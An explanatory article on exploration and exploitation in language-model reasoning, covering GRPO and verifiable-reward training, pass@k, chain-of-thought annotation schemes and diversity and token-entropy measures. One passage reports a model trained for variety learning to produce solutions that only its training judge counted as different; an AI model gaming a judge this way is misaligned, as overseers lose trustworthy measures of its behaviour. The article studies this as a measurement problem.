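# Exploration and exploitation in language model reasoning: how base models differ and what that means for reinforcement learning

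## What exploration and exploitation mean when a language model reasons

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. A base model is a language model that has learned to predict text and has had no further training, such as fine-tuning on demonstrations of good answers or reinforcement learning. Given a mathematics problem, it often writes out some working before giving an answer. This working is called its chain of thought, and one complete sampled answer, including the working, is called a rollout. Because tokens are drawn at random, two rollouts for the same problem can differ by anything from a single word to the whole method.

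A language model working on a problem can carry through the approach it already favours, which is exploitation, or start with or switch to a different one, which is exploration. Base models differ in how much of each they do and how well they do it. These differences matter for reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, because it can strengthen only what the model samples.

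The number game Countdown is a useful test case. The player must combine a set of numbers, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, to reach a target. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) give the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 with the target 32. One solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The sum 25 + 3 + 4 also equals 32, but it doesn't count because it leaves out the 30. They chose the game because it requires planning and search but little mathematical knowledge, so a failure is more likely to reflect poor problem-solving than something the model never learned.

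### One step of training

A program can easily check Countdown answers, so the game suits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, kept the objective used in earlier training from human feedback but replaced the learned reward model, a network that scores answers, with a function that verifies them. For mathematics, this function compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it can run tests. RLVR usually does not score the intermediate steps.

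The most common algorithm here is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced. In each step, the model writes a group of rollouts for the same problem, say eight attempts at the Countdown puzzle. A program checks each final expression and gives 1 for a correct one and 0 for a wrong one. If two are correct, the group average is 0.25. The algorithm subtracts that average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of the two correct rollouts more likely and the tokens of the six wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how much one update can gain from shifting any token's probability. The updated model then writes new rollouts for the next step.

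This score is called the advantage. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains it as how good an answer is relative to average. An older method, PPO, estimates that average with a second network about the same size as the model being trained. GRPO calculates it from the group of answers, which saves a lot of memory. The original version of GRPO scored answers with a learned reward model, but the calculation is the same when an automatic check scores them.

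Every token in a rollout gets the same score. Suppose a correct rollout contains a false start, 25 + 3 + 4, then a remark about the leftover 30, then a restart. The update makes all three more likely, because the procedure doesn't identify which part led to the reward. If all eight rollouts in a group fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and every score is zero. GRPO therefore learns only from informative groups, which contain both successes and failures.

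### Two slot machines

The terms exploration and exploitation come from the multi-armed bandit problem. In a simple version, a player chooses between two slot machines, one that pays out on 50 percent of pulls and one that pays out on 70 percent, without knowing either rate. If the player tries each machine once, there is a 15 percent chance (0.5 × 0.3) that the worse one pays out and the better one does not. In that case, a player who always pulls the machine with the better record will stay with the worse one and get, on average, 0.2 fewer payouts per pull than the better one would give. Pulling the machine that looks best is exploitation, and pulling the other to learn more about it is exploration, which gives up some expected winnings now for a chance of higher winnings later. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same trade-off to RLVR: too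 much exploration delays convergence, and too little can leave the model with a strategy that is better than similar ones but still poor.

The slot machine comparison can be applied to a language model's reasoning at different scales. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal version, in which each token is an action and the prompt plus the text so far is the situation in which the model acts. A long solution is then thousands of pulls in a row with a single payout at the end. *Know Thy Reasoner* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger unit, the approach. For a problem that asks for a closed form of a finite sum, induction, generating functions and telescoping are three different approaches. Solutions that share a strategy belong to the same approach, even if they carry it out differently. This is closer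 to what most people mean by trying something else, and it splits success into two parts: access, the probability of starting a given approach, and execution, the probability of finishing it correctly once started. The bandit has nothing that corresponds to execution, because a slot machine takes no skill to operate.

The bandit player also sees a payout after every pull. A model gets no such feedback in the middle of a chain of thought, so any change of approach has to be based on signs in its own text that something has gone wrong. More exploration does not always help, even within one chain. Choraria and colleagues worked out when switching approaches is better than retrying, for the simple case of two attempts and a model that can tell when the first has failed. Switching is better when the failures come mainly from approaches that are worse than the average of their alternatives. For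 example, the model should switch if its current approach works one time in ten and the others average four in ten, but retry if those figures are reversed.

### Three places where the words apply

Researchers apply the two words to moves within one chain of thought, to variety across rollouts, and to uncertainty at single tokens.

Within a chain, keeping 25 + 3 + 4 in Countdown and looking for a way to use the leftover 30 is exploitation. Dropping the sum and starting from 30 − 25 is exploration, and Gandhi and colleagues call that move backtracking, meaning the explicit revision of an approach after detecting an error. *NEX* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole chain as alternating phases. Its annotators counted hesitation words such as "wait", new hypotheses, case analysis and alternative proposals as exploration, and sustained calculation under a settled framework as exploitation.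 *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) cuts chains into short spans and sorts them into nine kinds. It counts computing, checking and setting up notation as exploitation, and hypothesizing and backtracking as exploration. The two schemes disagree about checking, because the passage that *NEX* prints as a typical exploration phase opens with the model stopping to check a small case, which the nine-way scheme would probably count as exploitation. Choraria and colleagues also point out that "wait" may mark a real change of approach or mere rumination.

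Variety across rollouts is a property of a set of answers to the same problem. Sixteen sampled solutions to the finite-sum problem are varied if, for example, some use induction and others telescope the sum. A rollout that never hesitates can still contribute to exploration if it uses a different strategy from the other fifteen. Rewording the same solution does not count. Yang and colleagues warn that most standard ways to encourage exploration act on token choices, so a model can produce many versions of a solution that all follow one high-level strategy.

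The smallest scale is the single token. Token entropy, −Σ p log p summed over the vocabulary, measures how spread out the model's probabilities are for the next token. If only two tokens are possible and they are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69 (with natural logarithms); if one of them has a probability of 99 percent, it is 0.06. *HTPO* (2026) reports that the highest values typically fall on connecting words such as "however", "therefore" and "because". It interprets these as the points where reasoning takes a direction, and low-entropy tokens as carrying out steps along the established path. Token entropy is a convenient measure because it takes almost no extra computation when the model samples a token, and nobody has to read the output.

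A model can explore in one of these three senses but not in another. For example, sixteen Countdown rollouts might all begin with 25 + 3 + 4, identify the leftover 30, and switch to 30 − 25. Each chain contains exploration, but there is none across the rollouts because they all try the same approaches. Something similar happens in real training. In *BODHI* (2026), models trained with RLVR recovered from misleading steps more often than models trained by distillation (on another model's outputs), even as the RLVR models' answers became less varied in meaning.

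Token entropy is the loosest of the three. In one of the *NEX* examples, a derivation about an orthogonal matrix has high entropy around "and thus" and "So" because those connectives have many synonyms, even though the argument does not change direction. Conversely, *ARES* (2025) notes that "but" and "however" can have very low entropy while marking a major turn. Chen and colleagues compared entropy with their own signal of exploration, the rate at which a stretch of text activates neurons that the chain had not used before. The correlation was 0.43, and the two disagreed on 34.7 percent of the 32-token segments. Their signal is also a proxy, and not always a persuasive one. It classes a near-deterministic run of additions as exploration because new neurons keep firing. A simpler reason to doubt entropy is that a problem has vastly more wrong solution paths than right ones, as Fu, Lin and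 colleagues (2026) observe in *The Illusion of Diversity*, so a model with more spread-out probabilities may just be making a greater variety of mistakes.

### Counting successes with pass@k

Most researchers compare models by measuring how often each model gets the right answer, which avoids these questions of labelling. The success rate p is the probability that one rollout from a given model solves a given problem. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k rollouts solves it, averaged over the problems in a test set, so pass@1 is the mean success rate.

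For a single problem pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, but nobody knows p, and putting an estimate from a few samples into that formula gives a biased result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that presented OpenAI's programming model Codex, gave the estimator that later work has adopted. Sample n rollouts, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

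pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sized subsets of the sample that contain no correct rollout.

With n = 16, c = 2 and k = 8, there are C(16, 8) = 12,870 ways to pick eight rollouts, and C(14, 8) = 3,003 of them include neither correct rollout, so the estimate is 1 − 3,003/12,870 ≈ 0.767. The naive formula with p = 2/16 gives 0.656. The naive estimate is too low on average because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so noise in the estimate of p raises the average estimated chance of failure.

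Repeated sampling raised the share of 164 programming problems that Codex solved from 28.8 percent with one sample per problem to 70.2 percent with a hundred. The best sampling temperature also depended on the number of samples. Raising the temperature flattens the token probabilities, so the model strays more often from the tokens it favours and its samples vary more. This variety was more useful when the model had more attempts. For a model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 with one sample and 0.8 with a hundred.

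Pass@k, which Deng and colleagues use to measure exploration, can be high even when a model doesn't explore. A model that always uses the same method and carries it out correctly a quarter of the time has a pass@8 of 0.90. A correct final answer can also follow from bad reasoning, although Deng and colleagues checked by hand and found that valid reasoning supported most of the correct answers they sampled.

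### Base models that have already seen reasoning

Current base models are often less simple than the definition at the start of this section suggests, because developers commonly add mid-training, a further round of next-token prediction on selected data, between pretraining on web text and the later stages. In the December 2026 lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) describes that data as the highest-quality web text plus reasoning traces, which begin to teach chain-of-thought behaviour and are crucial to scaling reinforcement learning well. Lambert considers it unclear whether a "true base model" with minimal chain-of-thought ability still exists, publicly or inside the labs. So when a base model backtracks fluently before any reinforcement learning, it may have learned the habit from ordinary web text, or its developers may have deliberately taught it during mid-training.

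Papers also use the term "base model" loosely. Maniparambil and colleagues call OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT their base model, although its developers had already fine-tuned it on instructions. "Starting model" is a safer term for the model that reinforcement learning begins from, whether or not it has already been fine-tuned.

Choosing the wrong starting model can also waste more computation than it used to. By Lambert's figures, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 took about 5 percent as many GPU-hours as pretraining. For Beam, a model that Reflection AI released in October 2026, it took more than 1.7 times as many. That computation goes into sampling rollouts and reweighting them. Most of the work that *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reviews suggests that reinforcement learning mainly makes a base model produce solutions it could already find, whereas Maniparambil and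 colleagues report that training on puzzles let their model solve mathematics problems that it could not solve before. In either case, the first updates can use only rollouts that the starting model already produces. Gandhi and colleagues state that reinforcement learning can amplify only behaviours that appear in successful attempts. Anyone planning a training run therefore needs to know what the base model already produces that reinforcement learning can amplify.

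## How to label exploration and exploitation inside a chain of thought

Sixteen rollouts on each of 500 problems produce 8,000 chains of thought, too many to read in full. To estimate how much exploration they contain, researchers can count words that often accompany a change of direction, ask a second model to count particular behaviours, or have it label every sentence by its role in the solution. Each method costs more to run than the one before and gives more detail. None is reliable enough to use without also reading some of the chains.

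### Counting marker words

Counting words takes only a script that searches each chain for "wait", "hmm" or "alternatively" and treats every hit as a sign that the model has reconsidered. But "wait" has several uses. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) includes a guidebook for labelling sentences by function, and its examples put the word in four categories. "Wait" on its own is a pause, "Wait, the problem says..." goes back to the question, and "Wait, we don't know... yet" checks the reasoning. Only "Wait, but maybe...", which proposes an alternative, is exploration.

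How often a model writes "Wait" also depends on its style. *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop* (Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues, 2026) trained models from four families to predict their own confidence partway through a chain, and measured it at each "Wait". Gemma-4-E2B wrote the word about four times per chain, while the other three families wrote it more than 20 times. Length does not seem to explain the gap, because Gemma's answers to problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, averaged 7,284 tokens, compared with 5,802 for GPT-OSS-20B. A word count can't show whether Gemma reconsiders less often or uses other words when it does.

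Many of these words also come after the model has settled on its answer. At each "Wait" in 480 chains from Nemotron-Nano-8B, Hosseini and colleagues had the model give its current answer and calculated its confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Answers given with higher confidence matched the model's final answer more often. After its confidence first reached 0.95, the model wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens. A "wait" in that stretch may introduce a second way of checking but is unlikely to lead to a different answer.

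A sudden rise in the count for one model under one prompt is still a good reason to read some of the chains, but the count is a poor basis for comparing model families.

### Asking a model to count behaviours

Gandhi and colleagues defined four behaviours that a second model can look for.

| Behaviour | What the model does | Typical wording | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | Drops an approach after finding an error and tries another | "This approach won't work because..." | Exploration |
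| Verification | Compares a result with what the problem requires | "Let's verify this result by..." | Both |
| Subgoal setting | Breaks the problem into intermediate steps | "To solve this, we first need to..." | Mostly exploitation |
| Backward chaining | Reasons from the desired result towards the given information | "To reach the target of 75, we need a number divisible by..." | Mostly exploitation |

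The roles in the last column are based on the meanings of exploration and exploitation. They don't come from Gandhi and colleagues, who chose all four behaviours because they depart from reasoning that runs straight from the question to the answer. Verification serves both purposes because the model continues with the same approach if a check succeeds and has a reason to change if it fails. Subgoals and backward chaining usually organise work on an approach the model has already chosen. When a model switches to one of them because something else has failed, the switch is exploration, and the backtracking count should already include it.

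Other researchers group the behaviours differently. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies subgoal setting as planning, and backward chaining, verification and backtracking as self-reflection. A total for "reflection" in one paper may therefore include behaviours that another paper leaves out.

Gandhi and colleagues counted four behaviours in each chain by prompting GPT-4o-mini with one question per behaviour and examples of what to look for. For each question, the model output the number of distinct occurrences. They used these counts to compare Qwen and Llama models before and during reinforcement learning. They set GPT-4o-mini's temperature to zero so that others could reproduce the counts, but they do not report how often it agreed with a human reader.

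The wording of the questions affects what gets counted. *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) prints the questions used in its version of the method. The backtracking question asks for cases where the model "explicitly goes back to try a different approach", so a switch the model doesn't mention doesn't count. The verification question also accepts short verdicts such as "Too high!". The other two questions are printed under the wrong headings, with the description of backward chaining under subgoal setting and the description of subgoals under backward chaining. In 811 answers from the base model Qwen2.5-7B, the paper reports 1,707 instances of backward chaining and only nine subgoals, although breaking a problem into steps is surely more common. If the code had the same mistake, that would explain these counts.

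### Labelling every sentence

The most resource-intensive procedure comes from research on how people solve mathematics problems. Alan Schoenfeld based his episode theory, published in 1985, on hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud as they worked on unfamiliar problems. The theory divides their work into episodes with different functions, such as reading the problem, planning and exploring.

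*Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the theory to DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. Human annotators labelled its answers to 38 mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. They gave each of the 3,087 sentences one of seven labels, and marked each of the 915 paragraphs as general solving, exploring or verifying. The paragraph labels are useful because when a model tries out an idea, most of the sentences are ordinary calculation, and only a label on the whole passage shows that it is a trial.

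ThinkARM, the later scheme that Li, Fan and colleagues built on this work, drops the paragraph labels because a single label per sentence is easier to apply on a large scale. It has eight types:

- **Read** restates the problem.
- **Analyze** draws inferences without calculating.
- **Plan** announces the next step.
- **Implement** carries out the step.
- **Explore** suggests a possibility without committing to it.
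- **Verify** judges a result or method.
- **Monitor** covers brief remarks such as "Hmm".
- **Answer** states an answer to the problem.

Sentences labeled Explore count as exploration, and Implement sentences and most Plan sentences count as exploitation. Verify sentences serve both. Analyze sentences can be either, depending on whether the approach is new.

Under the guidebook's rules, "Maybe we can try..." counts as Explore, but the calculation that follows it counts as Implement, even if the model soon abandons the attempt. This has a large effect on the results, because the Explore share measures how much of the text proposes alternatives and leaves out most of the text that pursues them.

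### A Countdown chain, line by line

Here is an invented chain for the earlier Countdown puzzle, with the labels that each scheme would probably give.

| Line | Text | ThinkARM label | Behaviour | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I have 25, 30, 3 and 4, and the target is 32. | Read | – | Neither |
| 2 | 25 + 3 + 4 = 32. | Implement | – | Exploitation |
| 3 | But that leaves out the 30, so it doesn't count. | Verify | Verification | Ends the first approach |
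| 4 | Wait. | Monitor | – | Neither |
| 5 | Maybe I could work back from the target instead. | Explore | Backtracking | Exploration |
| 6 | 32 is 8 × 4, so I need to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. | Plan | Backward chaining, subgoal setting | Exploitation of the new approach |
| 7 | 30 − 25 + 3 = 8. | Implement | – | Exploitation |
| 8 | (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32, and that uses every number. | Verify | Verification | Confirms the new approach |
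| 9 | The answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. | Answer | – | Neither |

The chain changes approach once, between lines 3 and 5. A word search finds one "wait", the behaviour count finds one backtrack, and ThinkARM finds one Explore sentence out of nine, so all three methods agree here. Line 6 is harder to label because an annotator could reasonably call it Analyze.

Small changes to the text break the agreement. If the model adds "Wait, is that really 32?" after line 2, the marker-word count doubles but the approach stays the same. If it instead writes only line 2 and then the bare expression (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32, it changes approach without a marker word, a stated check or an Explore sentence.

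Gandhi and colleagues saw something close to this in practice. Early in training, their Qwen model wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one expression after another until one worked. A falling verification count would suggest that the model had stopped checking, although it was still rejecting wrong answers. In Countdown, a program could avoid this mistake by counting the distinct expressions in a chain, but a written proof has nothing as easy to count.

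### What ThinkARM found

Li, Fan and colleagues collected answers from 15 models to 100 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions. The 1,500 answers contained 410,991 sentences. Human annotators labelled every answer to nine of the problems, a total of 7,067 sentences, and the researchers tested four models against those labels. GPT-5 matched the human labels most often, on 86.3 percent of sentences, so the researchers used it to label the full collection. For each sentence, they gave GPT-5 the guidebook, the problem and the sentences it had already labelled, and it produced a label with a short reason.

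They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance: (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). GPT-5's kappa was 0.83, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

The table gives the range across models in each group.

| Group | Explore (% of tokens) | Verify (%) | Implement (%) | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
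| Seven open reasoning models | 9.2–14.0 | 8.9–12.0 | 34–38 | 8,831–12,931 |
| Five ordinary instruction models | 0.2–2.6 | 3.4–4.8 | 41–66 | 690–2,649 |
| Three proprietary reasoning models, final answers only | 0.4–1.0 | 4.3–6.8 | 35–52 | 563–2,290 |

In the bottom row, OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash look like ordinary instruction models because their developers hide the reasoning, so the annotator saw only their written-up solutions. Their low Explore shares don't measure how much they explored before writing those solutions.

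None of the 15 is a base model. The top two rows compare models trained to reason at length with models answering in the usual way, so the gap between them can't show which base model explores more. Qwen3-32B falls into both groups, spending 11.6 percent of its tokens on Explore in its reasoning mode and 1.0 percent in its ordinary mode. With base models, the prompt will probably matter a great deal too.

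The share of each label also depends on the problems. On 50 grade-school questions from the GSM8K test, the Explore share of Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode fell to 3.5 percent, and verification took up 56 percent of its tokens. The two ordinary models in that comparison had no Explore sentences.

Li, Fan and colleagues then compared what tends to follow exploration in correct and incorrect answers. They fitted a logistic regression to 500 chains from five open reasoning models, predicting whether an answer was correct from features that included the share of each sentence type and how often one type directly followed another. Moving from Explore to Monitor (+0.41) or Analyze (+0.31) was associated with correct answers, while moving from Explore to Verify (−0.45) or straight to Answer (−0.41) was associated with incorrect ones. The features are standardised, so a coefficient of +0.41 means that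 one standard deviation more of that transition goes with about 1.5 times the odds of a correct answer, if the other features stay the same.

The largest coefficient was −0.54, for the Explore share, so the more of a chain a model spent exploring, the less likely it was to be right. Less exploration wouldn't necessarily help, because hard problems probably cause both more exploration and more wrong answers, and a regression on finished chains can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of exploring. The coefficients also have no error bars. According to the paper's summary, incorrect answers tend to continue with execution after exploring, but the full list of coefficients has no entry for Explore followed by Implement. The safer reading is that in successful chains the model more often pauses or analyses after suggesting an idea, while in unsuccessful ones it more often judges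 the idea at once or gives up and answers.

### How far to trust the annotator

An annotator can agree with human labels on 86 percent of sentences and still make large errors on the one label that matters. In the error tables that Li, Fan and colleagues publish for their four candidate annotators, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 were almost equal overall, at 86.3 and 86.1 percent. (The tables add up to 7,799 sentences instead of 7,067, and the reported accuracies match the larger number.) On the same text, humans found 654 Explore sentences, GPT-5 found 677 and GPT-4.1 found 562. For Verify, humans found 1,148, GPT-5 found 1,249 and GPT-4.1 found 855. A researcher who switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 between two experiments would measure 46 percent more verification even if the model under study had not changed.

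The direction of the error isn't stable either. In the SAT study by Li, Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 overcounted exploration. It gave the label to 9.6 percent of the test sentences, compared with 6.7 percent for the humans, mostly because it mistook confident analysis for tentative suggestion. Over all the labelled data, a detailed guidebook raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 60 to 68 percent on sentences and from 44 to 74 percent on paragraphs.

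ThinkARM doesn't report how often two humans agree with each other, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 14 percent is annotator error and how much comes from sentences, like line 6, that have no single right label. It also has no human labels for text from base models, which can ramble, repeat themselves or start a new problem after finishing the first. An annotator that labels tidy solutions accurately may do worse on such text. Before using any of these labels to compare base models, it is worth labelling a few hundred sentences of their output by hand and checking the error rate for Explore and Verify separately.

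### What to report

Longer answers tend to contain more of every behavior, so raw counts can mislead when models write different amounts. Taveekitworachai and colleagues counted 644 verifications by the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and only 195 by Qwen2.5-7B on the same questions. But Qwen2.5-Coder-7B also wrote about 2.4 million tokens, against 0.7 million for Qwen2.5-7B (average answer length times the number of questions). The two models therefore verified their work at nearly the same rate, 0.26 and 0.29 times per thousand tokens.

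Short answers cause the opposite problem because they leave little room to backtrack. Llama 3.1-8B averaged 49 tokens on the mathematics questions and never backtracked. A prompt that asked it to reason first raised the average to about 4,900 tokens, and the classifier still found only one backtrack. The second result is much stronger evidence than the first that the model tends not to backtrack.

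Comparisons between models should therefore use rates per thousand tokens or shares of tokens instead of raw counts. They should also report average length, because a share can rise while the amount of exploration falls. Li, Fan and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after training with L1, a method that uses reinforcement learning to keep reasoning within a set length. The Explore share rose from 13.2 to 15.1 percent, but the average answer shrank from 9,897 tokens to 2,437, so the text spent exploring fell from 1,309 tokens to 369. Hosseini and colleagues, who used the ThinkARM labels to compare models before and after training, found that their confidence training shortened the chains and left the shares nearly unchanged. Padding also affects rates, since a model that repeats itself after finishing will have a lower rate of every behaviour. Comparisons should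 also state the token budget. Gandhi and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens, which is enough for many Countdown attempts but would cut off most of the olympiad chains in ThinkARM long before the end.

The share of tokens used for exploration should be reported separately for correct and incorrect answers. Suppose two models both use 8 percent of their tokens to explore when they are right and 14 percent when they are wrong, and all their answers are the same length. If one solves 60 percent of the problems and the other 20 percent, their overall shares are 10.4 and 12.8 percent. The weaker model appears to explore more only because it fails more often. Separate figures also show whether backtracking occurs in correct answers. If a base model backtracks often but almost only in wrong answers, reinforcement learning has little backtracking to reinforce.

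## How to measure exploration across many answers and at single tokens

Sentence labels describe one chain of thought at a time, so they can't show whether other rollouts for the same problem take a different approach. To measure variety across rollouts, researchers sort the rollouts for one problem into groups, then count the groups and measure how evenly the rollouts are spread among them. The result depends heavily on the rule for putting two rollouts in the same group.

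### Sorting rollouts into groups

The easiest way to group samples is by their final answers. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) uses the distinct-answer fraction, the number of different final answers divided by the number of samples, so four different answers in 16 rollouts give 0.25. But most mathematics problems have one correct answer, so any additional answer is a mistake. A model that reaches the correct answer in all 16 rollouts by four different methods scores 1/16, the minimum, while a model that guesses wildly can score close to 1.

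Other measures compare the text of the rollouts, and *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses two of them. Textual diversity is 1 minus a rollout's average BLEU score against the other rollouts in its group, where BLEU measures overlap in short word sequences. Equational diversity is the share of a rollout's formulas that appear in none of the others, so a rollout with three unique formulas out of ten scores 0.3.

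Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* that text measures often fail to capture a solution's approach. The paper counts two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in mathematical tools, problem setup or viewpoint (coordinates instead of classical geometry, for example). Two annotators applied this definition to each of 80 pairs of solutions and agreed on 80 percent of the pairs. Measures based on word overlap and on embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) often disagreed with these labels. Correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text whatever the method, with a median word overlap of 61.2 percent, while rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0 makes one approach look like two. On solutions from three base models, text measures could usually distinguish one approach from two, but did much worse at distinguishing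 two from three.

Lee and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.2 group the solutions. It matched the human labels on 85 percent of the 80 pairs and disagreed on only two of the 64 pairs where both annotators had given the same label. The other ten disagreements were among the 16 pairs where the annotators had differed, so GPT-5.2 did no better than chance on these hard cases.

The judge's instructions also affect which solutions count as different. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) tells its judge to ignore small differences in wording or calculation and compare the core approach. *Poly-EPO* (2026) also separates solutions by the techniques they use at key intermediate steps, which should produce more groups. It keeps two solutions together if they differ only by an arithmetic slip, and puts spurious outputs in a group of their own.

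In Countdown, a program can group rollouts by their first calculation, such as 25 + 3 or 30 − 25. This takes little compute and anyone can reproduce it, but it can put the same solution in different groups, since (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 can start with 30 − 25 or with 30 + 3. It also groups a rollout that soon abandons 25 + 3 with those that continue with it. Solution coverage, the number of valid solutions a model finds, avoids both problems but ignores failed attempts.

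### Turning groups into a number

Suppose a model writes 16 rollouts and a judge finds four approaches. The simple count is 4 whether the rollouts divide evenly or 13 of them use the same approach. Shannon entropy takes the split into account:

H = −Σ q ln q,

where q is the share of rollouts in each group and the sum runs over the groups. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An even split gives ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. For a 12/2/1/1 split, the shares are 0.75, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625, and their terms are 0.216, 0.260, 0.173 and 0.173, which add up to 0.82.

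Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of approaches, the number of equally common approaches that would have the same entropy.

| Split of 16 rollouts | Approaches found | Entropy (nats) | Effective number | Approaches expected in 4 of the 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/4/4/4 | 4 | 1.39 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| 12/2/1/1 | 4 | 0.82 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 16/0/0/0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last column adapts the pass@k estimator. For each approach, it estimates the probability of drawing at least one rollout that uses it, then adds up these probabilities. Lee and colleagues use a version called cov@N, the expected number of different approaches among N correct solutions. With N = 16, the base model Qwen2.5-3B averaged 2.30 approaches and the larger Qwen2.5-7B averaged 1.96, although the larger model was more accurate on olympiad problems. The comparison covers 150 problems on which the 3B model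 and all its trained versions had produced at least 16 correct solutions, so it leaves out the problems where a new approach would help most.

A second judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored the 3B model at 2.03 on the same measure. The gap between the judges mattered more when Lee and colleagues trained the model with a reward for variety, as scored by the Qwen judge. In one run, coverage fell by 18 percent according to that judge and by 38 percent according to GPT-5.2. The model had learned to write solutions that only the Qwen judge counted as different. Anyone who trains against a judge needs a different one to measure the result.

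Measured variety also depends on which rollouts are counted. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on eight mathematics problems, used a judge to group the responses, and calculated the entropy across groups. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had more varied responses than the Qwen models but improved less on new problems. When they counted only responses whose reasoning supported the final answer, Llama's responses were no longer more varied. The Llama model had already been instruction-tuned, so this isn't a clean comparison of base models, but it is a good reason to measure variety among sound solutions separately.

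### Token entropy and forking tokens

Sorting rollouts takes many complete answers per problem, whereas token entropy can come from a single chain. With the position t and the temperature written in, its formula is

H_t = −Σ_j p_{t,j} ln p_{t,j}, with p_t = softmax(z_t / T).

Here j runs over the vocabulary, z_t holds the model's raw scores for the possible next tokens, and T is the temperature. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Entropy is calculated for each position in the text, so the same word, such as "so", can have high entropy in one sentence and almost none in the next.

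Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, calculated the entropy for more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote in its reasoning mode on AIME problems, at a temperature of 1. About half the tokens (50.64 percent) had an entropy below 0.01, which means that the model gave almost all the probability to one token. Only a fifth were above 0.672, which is close to the entropy of an even choice between two tokens (0.69). Connecting words such as "however" again had some of the highest averages, along with "wait" and "suppose". The tokens with the lowest averages were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions.

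Wang and colleagues call high-entropy tokens forking tokens, because they think these tokens determine which direction the reasoning takes. To test this, they set one temperature for tokens with entropy above 0.672 and another for the rest. Lowering the temperature at the forking tokens hurt AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the forking tokens worked far better than raising it elsewhere, where a higher temperature could turn the output into nonsense. These results show that randomness helps at the forking tokens and that the other tokens require precision, but they don't show that each fork is a choice between different approaches.

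They then trained Qwen3 base models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and computed the updates from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy.

| Base model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 |

Training the 8B model on the other 80 percent of tokens produced much worse results. This is partly because the update changes a sampled token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so a token with a probability of 0.99 contributes little. That would explain why dropping such tokens does no harm, but not why the 32B model improved. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so the 32B model's gains on the two exams amount to roughly two and three problems. The results from Llama-3.1-8B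 add little support. The base model solved about 1 percent of the training problems and often repeated itself. Even after fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's solutions, it scored so low that Wang and colleagues found the comparison less convincing.

The base model's forks are a good guide to where the trained model will be uncertain, which is more useful to know when choosing a base model. Wang and colleagues compared the 14B model after 1,360 training steps with its base model on the same text. Of the positions in the top fifth by entropy, 86.67 percent were the same for both models, whereas two unrelated rankings would share about 20 percent.

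### What high entropy can mean

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, looked for a link between entropy and exploratory behaviour in a base model, Qwen2.5-7B. They found higher average entropy in three places:

- words that connect or direct the argument, such as "first", "because" and "however"
- sentences containing words such as "verify" or "check"
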